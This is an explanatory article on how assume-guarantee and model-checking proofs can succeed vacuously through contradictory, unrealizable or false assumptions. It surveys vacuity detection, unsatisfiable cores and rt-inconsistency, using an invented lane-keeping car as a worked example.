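# Vacuous and unrealistically strong assumptions in assume-guarantee proofs

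## What is an assume-guarantee proof, and when does it prove nothing?

In an assume-guarantee proof, engineers prove that a system is safe by analysing each part separately and stating what it needs from the others. For instance, a car's steering controller may keep the car in its lane provided that the camera reports the car's position to within some tolerance. One team proves this about the controller, another shows that the camera meets the tolerance, and together the two results establish that the car stays in its lane. Engineers work this way because whole systems are usually too large to analyse at once, and because manufacturers often buy the parts from different suppliers.

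The idea of pairing assumptions with guarantees comes from program verification. Floyd-Hoare logic describes a piece of a program by what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards, and Bertrand Meyer later popularised the same pairing among software engineers as "design by contract". Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) unify the many later versions in one theory in their monograph *Contracts for System Design*, and date the boom in contracts for physical and continuously running systems to the 2000s. They see much of the practical value of contracts in making hidden assumptions explicit. If a designer at one level relies on a property of another level without recording it, nobody can check whether it holds.

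A proof can be logically valid and still give no information about the car on the road, because its assumptions contradict each other, no camera could meet them, or the camera the manufacturer fitted does not meet them. Logicians call a proof vacuous when it succeeds for a reason unrelated to the behaviour in question, typically because its assumption is never true.

### Contracts and the basic rule

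*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) sets out the simplest version of the theory, in which a component is a set of behaviours. A behaviour can be thought of as one possible history of all the signals in the system. A property is also a set of behaviours, and a component satisfies it when all the component's behaviours are in that set. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow.

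A contract for a component is a pair of properties, an assumption A and a guarantee G. It requires the component to deliver G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. An environment for the contract is any component that satisfies A. An implementation is any component that delivers G when connected to every such environment.

The basic rule joins two components, M1 and M2, to reach a property P of the whole system:

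- In every system that satisfies A, a system containing M1 also satisfies P.
- M2 satisfies A.
- Therefore M1 and M2, connected, satisfy P.

The rule is sound because connecting M1 to M2 can only remove behaviours from M2, so the combined system still satisfies A and, by the premise about M1, also satisfies P. Discharging an assumption means showing, by proof or measurement, that it holds for the component or environment it describes. Here, that means showing that M2 satisfies A.

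Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied the rule to an aircraft that taxis by camera. M1 is the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, M2 is the camera and the neural network that interprets its images, and P is the property that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. They could analyse M1 with standard model checking, which searches every state of a finite model. They judged a formal check of M2 infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and the random conditions outside it. Instead, they proposed checking the network's outputs against A during operation. The proof therefore has one established premise and one that still has to be checked, and a bad assumption in the second can go unnoticed for a long time.

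The established premise is a conditional, "if A then P", which is false only when A holds and P fails. If A fails, the conditional is true whether or not P holds. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, build this into their definitions, whose correctness they checked with Coq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. A state of the system satisfies the contract if it lies outside the assumption A or inside the guarantee G, and a component implements the contract if all its states satisfy it.

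The convention is sensible in ordinary cases. If an owner fills the brake lines with water, the resulting failure should not count against the brake supplier. But the convention puts no lower limit on A. As A shrinks, G has to hold in fewer situations, and when A is empty, every component implements the contract, including one that does nothing.

The premise that M2 satisfies A guards against a contradictory A. If M2 has any behaviour, it cannot satisfy an assumption that no behaviour satisfies, so the attempt to prove the premise will fail. Engineers lose this protection if they skip the proof or carry it out on a model of M2 that has no behaviours.

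### A lane-keeping example

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real vehicle. A car drives along a lane, and x is its sideways distance from the centre in metres. At each time step the camera reports x + e, where e is the perception error. The controller steers back by half of the reported offset. Wind and the slope of the road push the car sideways by w, which is at most 0.1 m in either direction. The offset at the next step, x', is then

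x' = x − 0.5(x + e) + w = 0.5x − 0.5e + w.

Here, the basic rule's M1 is the controller and the car's motion, including the limit on w, and M2 is the camera and its network. The assumption A is a perception error bound, |e| ≤ ε at every step for some number ε. The property P is that |x| never exceeds 0.9 m, the room the car has before a wheel crosses the line.

Suppose that |x| ≤ r at some step. The three terms on the right can at worst all push the same way, so

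|x'| ≤ 0.5r + 0.5ε + 0.1.

The car is still within r at the next step if the right-hand side is at most r, which rearranges to r ≥ ε + 0.2. A car that starts within such an r therefore stays within it at every later step. The inequality is tight because the new offset can equal 0.5r + 0.5ε + 0.1, which happens when x = r, e = −ε and w = 0.1.

Setting r to the lane margin of 0.9 m gives ε ≤ 0.7. A larger ε would not work, because a constant error of −ε and a steady push of 0.1 m drive the car towards an offset of ε + 0.2. Assuming ε = 0.1 instead gives r = 0.3, so a car that starts within 30 cm of the centre stays within 30 cm of it. The algebra is correct in both cases, but the tighter result, which looks better, assumes a camera seven times as accurate.

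A real camera might keep its error under 0.7 m only while the car is roughly in its lane. Such a camera does not satisfy A unconditionally, so the basic rule does not apply, because the car's position depends on the camera and the camera's accuracy depends on the car's position. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) names this sort of circular reasoning as the main issue in the early work on formal behavioural contracts. The circularity is harmless in the lane example because each step relies only on the bound from the step before. If |x| ≤ 0.9 now, the present error is at most 0.7, so |x'| ≤ 0.9 at the next step, and the argument repeats from there.

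### Contradictory, unrealizable and false assumptions

Suppose the steering team assumes |e| ≤ 0.1. Another engineer, who knows that the mechanics mounted the camera off centre, adds the assumption that e is always at least 0.2. No value of e meets both conditions, so a verification tool will confirm any claim about the car, including that it stays in its lane, that it stays within a millimetre of the centre, and that it drives off the road. Such proofs are vacuous. The contradiction is easy to spot here, but in a large model the conflicting statements may belong to different components and different teams, which is why automatic checks for vacuous proofs exist.

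An unrealizable contract is harder to spot, because it may contain no contradiction. Suppose the camera's contract guarantees |e| ≤ 0.1 and its assumption allows snow. Suppose also that snow hides the lane markings so thoroughly that a car at x = 0 and a car at x = 0.5 produce the same image. The network's report depends only on the image, so it is the same in both cases. To meet the guarantee, that report would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 for the first car and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. An acceptable report exists for each car, but no component can pick the right one from the image alone. With a bound of 0.7 this problem disappears, because a report of 0.25 is wrong by only 0.25 m for either car.

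Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2016) give a smaller example in *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability*. A component receives two numbers and must output "true" if the first is less than or equal to the second, and "false" if it is greater than or equal to the second. This is easy to build under the assumption that the numbers always differ. Without that assumption, equal inputs require both outputs at once, so no component can meet the contract. A search for a single input and output that satisfy the contract would still succeed, for example with inputs 1 and 2 and output "true". Katis and colleagues report that their realizability check, which requires a suitable output for every permitted input, exposed conflicts in case studies that this kind of search had missed. A system proof that assumes an unrealizable camera contract applies only to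 cars that nobody can build.

An assumption can also be consistent, and achievable by some camera, yet false of the camera on the car. Suppose the fitted network's error is at most 0.1 m in ordinary light but −0.8 m when the sun is low. If the car starts from the centre of the lane in low sun, with the wind at its worst, its offset grows to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 m, and on the fourth step it crosses the line at 0.9375 m. The theorem with ε = 0.1 is still true, but it doesn't apply to this car when the sun is low.

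Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as a formula. A guarantee proved of a model applies to the deployed system only if the assumption holds for that particular pairing of model and system. They therefore require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. The pair of conflicting error bounds is unsatisfiable, while statements like "We assume the environment behaves reasonably", which they left out of their survey as untestable, are unfalsifiable.

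Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance from 2014 to 2024 and identified 423 assumptions. They found that authors frequently underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state those about neural networks explicitly. The survey covers only what researchers write down, in a sample picked partly for variety, and doesn't estimate how often the assumptions fail in the field. It does suggest that many published guarantees would be hard to test against a real camera.

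The remedies differ as well. A computer can search for contradictions in the contracts and the model, and for unrealizability once the model includes what the component can observe. These searches can't show what the network does at sunset, so someone has to measure that or establish it another way.

### Stronger than necessary

A much milder objection to an assumption is that it is stronger than the proof needs. In the lane example, ε = 0.1 is stronger than necessary, since 0.7 would do. That follows from the lane margin, whereas whether 0.1 is unrealistically strong depends on the camera. If the camera's error does stay within 0.1 m, the proof applies and gives a tighter result than required. If the error reaches 0.5 m, the proof no longer applies, but the car is still safe, because repeating the derivation with ε = 0.5 shows that it stays within 0.7 m of the centre. If the error can reach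 0.8 m in the bad direction, repeating the derivation will not help, and the engineers have to change the controller or the camera, or restrict when the car may drive.

Even the 0.7 figure is stricter than necessary, because it treats all errors of the same size alike. The equation for x' depends on x and e only through x − e, so the next offset is guaranteed to stay within 0.9 m exactly when 0.5|x − e| + 0.1 ≤ 0.9, or |x − e| ≤ 1.6. A car in the middle of the lane can tolerate an error of 1.6 m in either direction. At x = 0.9 the permitted errors run from −0.7 to 2.5, since a positive error there makes the controller steer harder towards the middle. The condition |x − e| ≤ 1.6 is the weakest assumption for this controller and margin, relative to the signals x and e, meaning the least demanding condition on M2 that still makes P hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such assumptions automatically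 for finite models. A car on the road could not easily monitor this one, though, because it depends on the true offset, which the car does not know and needs the camera to estimate.

An overly strong assumption can be useful. Before computing any weakest assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked their controller under the assumption of perfect perception, to find faults unrelated to the network. The equivalent assumption in the lane example is ε = 0, which gives r = 0.2. Such a check is harmless as a debugging step, but it becomes misleading when someone later cites the result, without its assumption, as evidence that the car is safe.

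### What "consistent" means

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these defects, and the word "consistent" causes most of the confusion. In contract theory, Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if some implementation exists and compatible if some environment exists. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) gives a simple test for both properties in saturated contracts. Saturating a contract replaces its guarantee G with "G or not A", where A is its assumption, without changing its implementations or environments. The saturated contract is consistent if the new G is non-empty, and compatible if A is non-empty.

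If the assumptions contradict each other, A is empty, so "not A" covers everything, and so does the saturated G. Every component then implements the contract, so it counts as consistent, and the contradiction shows up only as incompatibility. Consistency in this sense therefore doesn't show whether the assumptions can all hold at once.

In its simplest form, the set-based theory does not distinguish inputs from outputs, so it also allows implementations that restrict their own inputs. With its assumption removed, the comparison contract of Katis and colleagues passes the test of a non-empty G because a component that never receives equal numbers counts as an implementation. A real component cannot control which numbers it receives.

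Tools use terms such as "consistent" in other ways too. The check that Katis and colleagues call the traditional consistency check searches for one combination of inputs and outputs that satisfies the contract, so "consistent" there means roughly that the requirements are jointly satisfiable. *Assume-Guarantee (A/G) Contracts*, a documentation page for the contract-checking tool PyCASSE, lists separate commands for compatibility, consistency and feasibility. The only safe way to interpret a tool's result is to look up what the tool computes.

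From here on, assumptions are "consistent" if they can all be true at once in at least one behaviour of the modelled system, which is close to what contract theory calls compatibility. A contract is "realizable" if some component can always produce outputs that satisfy G, for any inputs that A allows. Guarantees are "jointly satisfiable" if they can all hold together in at least one case, which is a weaker condition than realizability.

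## How can a checker tell that a proof succeeded for the wrong reason?

When a property fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, a trace of the system on which the property is false. Engineers can replay the trace and judge whether it makes sense. When the property holds, most model checkers return only the verdict, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), so engineers have nothing to inspect. Vacuity detection tests such a result by changing part of the property and running the checker again. If the property holds whatever replaces that part, the part played no role in the result.

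In 1994, Beatty and Bryant described the basic case, which they called antecedent failure, where "if P then Q" holds only because P never occurs in the model. The usual remedy was to write an extra check by hand for each property to confirm that P occurs. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh published an automatic method in 1997 and a longer account of it in 2001.

The 1997 IBM paper also reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure that later papers often repeat. Armoni and colleagues quote the full sentence, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes most of it. The sentence summarises one company's experience and gives no count of designs or specifications. It covers only first runs, so it does not estimate how many finished proofs are vacuous. According to the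 same sentence, vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

### The replacement test

Take the requirement that every request is eventually served. In temporal logic, the usual language for properties of running systems, it reads

G(r → F s)

Here r means that a request arrives and s that the system serves one. F means "now or at some later moment", and G in front of a bracket means "at every moment". (This G has no connection with the guarantee G of a contract.)

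Beer and colleagues called a property vacuous if it holds and one of its parts could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but a checker needs to test only the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. For F s, that replacement is "false", which can never be satisfied, so if the property still holds with "false" in place of F s, it holds with any formula there. For r, it is "true", which amounts to a request at every moment, because more requests create more obligations.

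Kupferman and Vardi generalised this into a test that uses polarity, meaning the number of negations that apply to a part of the formula. The left side of an arrow counts as negated, because r → F s is short for "not r, or F s". The tester replaces a part under an even number of negations by "false" and a part under an odd number by "true", and then runs the checker again. If the new formula holds, the original is vacuous in that part. The example gives two checks:

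- Replacing F s by "false" gives G(r → false), which is the same as G(¬r). If this holds, no request ever occurs, which is antecedent failure.
- Replacing r by "true" gives G(true → F s), which is the same as G(F s). If this holds, the system goes on serving for ever whether or not anyone asks, and the request is irrelevant.

All three of the following systems satisfy the original property, and the two checks tell them apart.

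| System | G(r → F s) | G(¬r) | G(F s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request ever arrives, and the system never serves | holds | holds | fails |
| Requests may arrive, and the system serves at every tenth step regardless | holds | fails | holds |
| Requests may arrive or stop, and the system serves one step after each request and at no other time | holds | fails | fails |

The first system almost certainly contains a mistake, probably in the model of whatever sends the requests. The second may be fine, since many real schedulers follow a fixed timetable. It satisfies a stronger property than the one being checked.

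The failed checks on the third system provide evidence missing from a successful check alone. The counterexample to G(¬r) is a trace that contains a request. The original property holds on every trace, so service must follow the request on this one. An engineer can replay this witness trace like any counterexample. The counterexample to G(F s) is a trace on which service eventually stops for good. Requests must have stopped too, or the original property would have failed.

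However, a witness is a single trace. If a faulty model allows one request at start-up and none afterwards, G(¬r) still fails, so the property passes the test even though the proof covers almost none of the traffic the system will receive.

### What the test finds in practice

The IBM method of 1997 was narrower than the Kupferman-Vardi test because it applied to a restricted class of formulas and replaced only one part of each. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi examined what these restrictions leave out, using a model of a floating-point multiplier among other examples.

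The multiplier takes three clock cycles, so engineers write its properties in the form "if p holds now, q holds three cycles later". The IBM method replaces q with "false", which reduces the property to the claim that p never occurs. Because p occurs in the first cycle, that claim failed every time, and the method reported no problem.

Purandare and Somenzi then replaced every elementary part of the formulas, one at a time. One property was that if a multiplication starts with valid inputs, the output is valid. Of its 24 replacements, 20 passed. These passes led them to an input signal that the model of the environment had left unassigned, and to an overflow that could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. They also learned that the output was always valid, so the property did not need its precondition.

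They checked 588 properties across 88 models, and 470 held. The thorough test found at least one vacuous part in 100 of those 470 (21%), or 17% of all 588. The IBM method could handle 411 of the properties and flagged 34, which is only 6% of all 588. The similarity between the 17% here and IBM's 20% is therefore partly a coincidence.

Some of the extra findings were not useful. In a model of philosophers sharing chopsticks around a table, one property is that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick. The test reported parts of this property as vacuous because the property is equivalent to a shorter formula about two bits of the model's encoding. Purandare and Somenzi classed this report as noise, though they judged that most vacuous passes led to better verification.

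The simplest implementation needs a separate run of the model checker for each replacement. Purandare and Somenzi reduced this work by evaluating the property and all its variants in one pass and sharing the intermediate results. In the worst case the work still grows with the square of the formula's length, but in most of their experiments the thorough check took about as long as plain model checking.

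### Testing a contract

A contract with assumption A and guarantee G has the form A → G, so the replacement test applies to it. If the formula is still true in the model after G is replaced with "false", then A never holds, and the assumption excludes every behavior of the model, as a contradictory assumption would. If the formula is still true after A is replaced with "true", then G holds without any assumption. The assumption is then unnecessary, which may be good news or a sign that G is too weak.

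In the lane-keeping example, the assumption is that the camera's error satisfies |e| ≤ 0.7 at every step, and the guarantee is that a car starting within 0.9 m of the centre stays within 0.9 m. Both altered claims are false in this example. To refute the claim that A never holds, a checker could return the worst case from the earlier derivation, in which error and wind together hold the car at x = 0.9, the edge of its permitted range, forever. This witness is informative because it shows that the guarantee holds with no margin.

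The checker could just as well return a trace in which the car stays in the middle of the lane with a perfect camera and no wind. That trace also satisfies the assumption, but it hardly tests the guarantee. Engineers who want a more demanding witness have to request it, for instance by checking the claim that |x| never exceeds 0.85 while the assumption holds, and inspecting the counterexample.

Without any assumption, the claim that the car stays in its lane fails on traces like the low-sun drive, where the camera's error exceeds the bound. This counterexample shows that the proof relies at least partly on the error bound.

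An assumption can also make part of the guarantee vacuous without contradicting anything. Suppose the steering team adds a buzzer that must sound whenever the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre. They prove this under the tighter bound |e| ≤ 0.1, for a car that starts within 0.3 m. The car then always stays within 0.3 m of the centre, so the proof succeeds even if nobody has connected the buzzer. A checker can detect this by replacing "the buzzer sounds" with "false" and finding that the resulting claim, that the car is never more than 0.5 m from the centre, still holds. Under the looser bound |e| ≤ 0.7, for a car that starts within 0.9 m, that claim fails, and the team can prove the requirement only by using the buzzer's design.

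Overconfidence about perception therefore undermines proofs about safety mechanisms the most, because these mechanisms matter only when something else has gone wrong. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe the same pattern in the request example, where an environment that sends no requests by itself makes the property true of any system placed in it.

Most contracts contain several assumptions, and testing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose two teams each record a bound on the camera's error, |e| ≤ 0.7 and |e| ≤ 0.6. The lane proof still succeeds if an engineer removes only one bound, so the test reports each as irrelevant, but the proof fails if the engineer removes both. Gurfinkel and Chechik introduced mutual vacuity for such cases in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (2004). A property is mutually vacuous in several parts only if one can replace all of them at once.

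A checker can detect vacuity with a logic that has more than two truth values. In the simplest version, it replaces part of the formula with a third value, "matters", and evaluates the formula by fixed rules. For example, "false and matters" is false, while "true and matters" is "matters". If the result is "matters", the property depends on that part. Additional values track several parts and their combinations. Each of the teams' two error bounds is vacuous separately, but the two are not mutually vacuous.

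### What should count as vacuous?

Replacing part of a property with "true" or "false" can give the wrong answer when that part occurs with both polarities. Armoni and colleagues illustrate this with G(p → p), which is true whatever p is and should count as vacuous. Replacing the first p with "true" gives G(p), and replacing the second with "false" gives G(¬p). Both may fail, so the test does not detect the vacuity. The problem is common in industrial specification languages, where a single "exclusive or" gives its operands both polarities.

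The checker replaces every occurrence of p in the property with a new signal x and requires the property to hold however x varies from moment to moment. A property that still holds is called "trace vacuous". The check needs one additional variable in the model, and otherwise takes about as much computation as checking the original property.

They rejected the older definition, in which the replacement must be a formula of the specification language, because its verdict can depend on unrelated signals. For example, in a model whose only signal, p, is always true, every formula is either always true or always false. The property "if p holds now, p holds at the next step" therefore passes with any replacement for p, so it is vacuous. If the model also has a signal q that flips at each step and has no influence on p, the replacement "if q holds now, q holds at the next step" fails. The property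 is then no longer vacuous, although nothing about p has changed.

Another candidate definition makes the value of x depend only on the state of the model, so x cannot change between two visits to the same state. Armoni and colleagues found that results count as vacuous too easily under this definition. Deciding vacuity this way is also co-NP-complete in the size of the model, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. However, they proved that if all occurrences of a part have the same polarity, the definitions agree and the simple replacement is sufficient. The test on a contract is therefore safe, because A as a whole occurs once, on the left of the arrow, and G occurs once, on the right.

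Gurfinkel and Chechik's later paper extends the search to branching-time logics, which can also express that some future is possible. They show that trace vacuity is unreliable for these logics and propose bisimulation vacuity, which gives the same verdict on any two models that can match each other step for step. Deciding bisimulation vacuity for CTL, a common branching-time logic, is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. But detecting vacuous success is no harder than model checking for properties that must hold on all behaviours, which include lane keeping and most other safety requirements.

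Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, objected to the direction of this work. Some definitions needed slow algorithms, and studies reported that verification engineers did not regard all the vacuities found as problems, so a user could wait a long time for results that did not interest her. The paper returned to antecedent failure and extended it to conditions that unfold over time. For example, a requirement might be "if a request arrives and the system accepts it two steps later, service follows". Requests and acceptances may both be common in the model, but if an acceptance never comes two steps after a request, the complete condition never occurs.

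Ben-David and colleagues call this temporal antecedent failure. They detect it and explain its cause using the automaton that the model checker builds for the original property, and they report a negligible increase in running time. In their experience, this failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

The IBM team made nearly the same claim in 1997, and Ben-David co-wrote both papers. The two claims are consistent with the complaints about noise if they refer to antecedent failure and its close relatives, since the philosophers' chopsticks and the timetabled server are vacuous in other ways. Both claims rest on experience. For a contract, it is sensible to treat an assumption that never holds as an error until someone explains it, and to ask the designer about an unnecessary assumption.

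### Looking inside the proof

A checker can examine the proof it has already produced instead of altering the property. In *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004), Namjoshi argued that vacuity is a defect in the justification for a result and that the existing definitions were too broad. He proposed a narrower definition that requires only inspecting the proof the model checker generates.

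Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (2010), contrast two definitions of vacuity. Theirs counts part of a property as vacuous if at least one proof avoids it, while Namjoshi's requires that every proof avoid it. Suppose two independent machines run side by side, one keeping p true and the other keeping q true, and the property is "p always holds or q always holds". A proof can rely on either machine alone, so the property is vacuous in p and also in q under the first definition. Namjoshi's definition would flag neither, because each has a proof that uses it.

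Simmonds and colleagues detect vacuity from the proof the checker has already produced, which avoids running the checker again. They work with bounded model checking, which covers the model's behaviour only up to a chosen number of steps. The checker translates this behaviour, and the claim that the property fails, into one set of logical constraints. If no assignment of values satisfies them all, the property holds up to that number of steps. A modern solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. If a signal of the property is absent from the core, the property is vacuous in that signal. A refinement called local irrelevance also catches signals that appear in the core but do not link the model's constraints to those of the property.

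With local irrelevance, their tool was at most 3% slower than the simple method in 95% of the tests, and usually much faster. But local irrelevance cannot show that a proof is free of vacuity, because a different proof might avoid a signal that this one uses. In one property of a production-cell model, all six signals were vacuous and local irrelevance found none of them. Their tool therefore finishes with ordinary replacement checks on the remaining signals.

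Cores are perhaps more useful for examining the model than for examining the property. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen extended the idea to inductive proofs, and so to runs of any length. Their inductive validity core is a subset of the model's constraints that suffices to prove the property. It is minimal if the proof fails when any one constraint is removed from it. When the constraints are components' assumptions and guarantees, the core lists the ones a system proof relies on.

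For the lane proof with |e| ≤ 0.7, the core contains the equation of motion, the wind limit, the error bound and the starting position. If the model also includes the assumption that the car drives no faster than 30 m/s, the core omits it. A reviewer might then ask why speed makes no difference to lane keeping, and discover that the equation of motion leaves out speed.

A property can have several minimal cores. In the lane model, the contradictory pair from the earlier example, |e| ≤ 0.1 and e ≥ 0.2, is a minimal core by itself, since anything follows from a contradiction. Any reviewer would see a problem with a proof of lane keeping that doesn't involve the steering. But the starting position, the equation of motion, the wind limit and |e| ≤ 0.1 form another minimal core, which looks normal. A tool that returns only one core may return the second, so engineers still need to check separately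 that the assumptions can all hold at once.

### Assumptions that are false only outside the model

All these methods compare the property only with the model or with a proof about the model, so they cannot detect an assumption that is satisfiable in the model but false of the real component. They can expose a modelling error that removes behaviours or makes part of the property irrelevant, as with the multiplier's unassigned input.

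In the example of the camera that fails in low sun, the steering team assumes |e| ≤ 0.1 and proves that the car stays in its lane. The assumption holds on some of the model's traces, so the contract is not vacuous, and the checker can supply a witness trace with realistic wind and a car that steers back from the edge. Removing the assumption breaks the proof, which shows that the proof depends on the bound. The proof core contains the bound, the equation of motion and the wind limit, as it should. The real car still crosses the line when the sun is low, because the model does not include the sun.

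## Can all the assumptions hold at once?

A solver will reject the earlier pair of conditions, |e| ≤ 0.1 and e ≥ 0.2, because no value of e meets both. Most conflicts between assumptions occur only in some states. Suppose the steering team assumes |e| ≤ 0.1, and the camera's interface document says that the camera rounds its estimates to multiples of 0.5 m. Each assumption is easy to satisfy alone, and both can hold at x = 0, where the camera can report 0 with no error. They conflict at x = 0.25, because the nearest possible reports, 0 and 0.5, are both off by 0.25 m.

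### Three levels of checking

The check that takes the least computation uses a solver to find one assignment, a set of values that meets all the assumptions at a single moment. The solver returns x = 0 and e = 0, so the check passes. An assignment with x = 0.5 and a report of 0.5 would also pass.

A stronger check is whether some infinite behaviour meets the assumptions at every step. If the check leaves out the equation of motion, nothing connects one step to the next, so a car that sits at x = 0.5 forever with a perfect report can satisfy it.

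The third check adds the modelled dynamics. When the camera reports 0.5, the controller steers back by 0.25 m, and the wind changes the result by at most 0.1 m. A car at x = 0.5 therefore moves to between 0.15 and 0.35. No multiple of 0.5 lies within 0.1 m of any point in that range, so the assumptions can't both hold at the next step. But a car at x = 0 with no wind can stay there indefinitely.

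| Starting position | One assignment | Infinite behaviour, ignoring motion | Infinite behaviour with motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.25 | none | none | none |
| x = 0.5 | exists | exists | none |
| x = 0 | exists | exists | exists |

Only the third level matches the definition of consistent assumptions used here. If the model allows the car to start at the centre, the two assumptions are consistent. They are still a problem because they exclude behaviours that a real car would have.

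For a car that starts at the centre, the assumptions imply that the camera reports 0 at every step, so the controller never steers. The wind alone could carry the car to 0.13 m, but the assumptions fail there, so the proof excludes that case. The team can therefore prove that the car stays within 0.1 m of the centre, and the proof would still succeed with the steering disconnected. Without rounding, the team could prove only a limit of 0.3 m from the 0.1 m error bound, so making the camera coarser appears to have improved the result.

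The two teams probably meant different things by "the camera's estimate". If the network's raw estimate is accurate to 0.1 m and the software then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.5 m, the total error can reach 0.35 m. The earlier derivation then shows that the car stays within 0.55 m of the centre, which is still inside the 0.9 m margin.

### Over-constrained models

Engineers call a model over-constrained when its constraints rule out behaviours that they meant to include. The risk is greatest in declarative models, which describe a system by listing facts about it, because each added fact can silently remove behaviours. *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores* (Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues, 2003) proposes a way to find such mistakes in Alloy, a declarative modelling language. When a check finds no counterexample, their tool marks the parts of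 the model that are not in the solver's unsatisfiable core.

Their introductory example is a web cache that should return only fresh pages. The model included the assumption that all servers hold fresh pages, and it counted caches as servers, so the conclusion followed immediately. The tool marked the rule for updating the cache as irrelevant, which is suspicious in a proof about caching. One of the researchers had made this mistake while simplifying a more detailed model.

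The tool also exposed a flaw in a model of the Firewire protocol that had been thought sound. The model declared seven types of operation, but the command that ran the check allowed at most six. No behaviour could satisfy both, so the check had passed without examining any. Core extraction identified the cause immediately.

Core extraction did worse on partial over-constraints. In a model of Iolus, a scheme for encrypted group messages, a mistake required a whole group to share a key that only a subgroup should have had. This ruled out many legitimate behaviours, but the proof still used most of the model, so the core looked normal. It looked suspicious only after the researchers restricted the check to cases with at least three key servers, when the transition rules and the property itself dropped out. In another version of the Firewire model, a single keyword limited each operation to one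 node or link, and core extraction didn't locate the fault. Torlak, Chang and Jackson (2008), in *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, later gave a method for extracting cores from which nothing can be removed.

The Iolus case suggests that engineers can routinely use a solver to search for behaviours they know to be possible. In the lane model, they could search for a behaviour in which the wind pushes the car 0.1 m to the left twice in a row, starting from the centre. The solver would find none, which would reveal the conflict between the two camera assumptions.

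### Conflicts that appear only after certain histories

The car at x = 0.5 meets both assumptions now but cannot keep meeting them. Hardware verification engineers call this a dead-end state. They usually restrict a chip's inputs to those its surroundings can produce, and these restrictions can leave no permitted input. For example, one rule might require a sender to keep its request raised until the chip acknowledges it, while another limits requests to four clock cycles. If the chip needs five cycles to respond, no input is permitted in the fifth. The model checker cannot explore beyond that point, so it misses any fault that would have appeared later.

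Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, defined the same problem for requirements with time limits. A set of requirements is rt-inconsistent if some finite history satisfies all of them so far, but every continuation violates at least one. They illustrate it with two requirements for a car's infrared lamps:

- After a diagnostic request, the lamps never stay off for more than 10 seconds.
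- While a diagnostic request is active, and for 6 seconds afterwards, the lamps stay off.

Suppose a request arrives at second 4, while the lamps are off, and stays active until second 10. The first requirement says that the lamps must come on by second 14, and the second keeps them off until second 16. Neither requirement has been violated before second 14, but every continuation will violate at least one of them. An ordinary consistency check still passes, because it finds a behaviour with only short, widely spaced requests that meets both requirements.

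Engineers can repair the conflict by weakening the second requirement. They can also add requirements that a request lasts at most 3 seconds and that at least 10 seconds pass before the next one. The lamps may then come on again after 9 seconds, within the 10-second limit. These added requirements are assumptions about whatever sends the requests, and someone has to discharge them.

Post and colleagues searched for such conflicts automatically by translating each requirement into an automaton with clocks, combining the automata, and using the model checker UPPAAL to look for states that no run can leave. They checked six sets of 9 to 17 requirements each from automotive projects at Bosch. Bosch had already reviewed all six sets thoroughly, and a formal check confirmed that they were consistent in the ordinary sense. Three were still rt-inconsistent, and the responsible engineers acknowledged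 and corrected the errors. In one correction, they deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven.

Two of the other sets passed, and UPPAAL ran out of memory on the sixth. The successful runs took from under a second to about 76 minutes, and debugging each faulty set took half a day to a day. Six components from one company can't establish a general error rate, but three errors in reviewed documents show that human review misses this kind of conflict. In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Post and Hoenicke also evaluated a tool chain at Bosch that checks ordinary consistency, rt-consistency and vacuity together.

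### Trying to prove "false"

Program provers have the same weakness. A function's contract pairs an assumption about its inputs, the precondition, with a guarantee about its result, the postcondition. A contradictory precondition makes every postcondition provable, whatever the code does. A contradictory axiom is worse because it affects every function whose proof can use it.

Provers even offer this effect as a convenience. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) presents tasks in which a language model writes both code and proof. It shows an unfinished function whose body contains `assume(false)` and a dummy return value. The prover accepts this placeholder under any postcondition, which is useful while the code is unfinished but makes the proof worthless if the placeholder remains.

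Real contradictions are rarely so easy to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in a mathematical problem written for Lean, a proof assistant. The problem concerned the smallest period N of a sequence, so the statement assumed that no number below N was a period. But in Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and the definition made 0 a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore could not all hold, and a one-line contradiction proved the theorem.

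A smoke test looks for such contradictions by asking the prover to prove "false" from the assumptions. If the steering code requires both |e| ≤ 0.1 and e ≥ 0.2, the prover succeeds, and any other proof from these assumptions would not show that the code is correct. Programmers can also place the test after a particular line of code, where a proof of "false" means either that the assumptions conflict or that the program never reaches that line. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), which presents a method for checking that a program still behaves as it did before a change, includes a similar test because an impossible precondition would make its main theorem true of any program.

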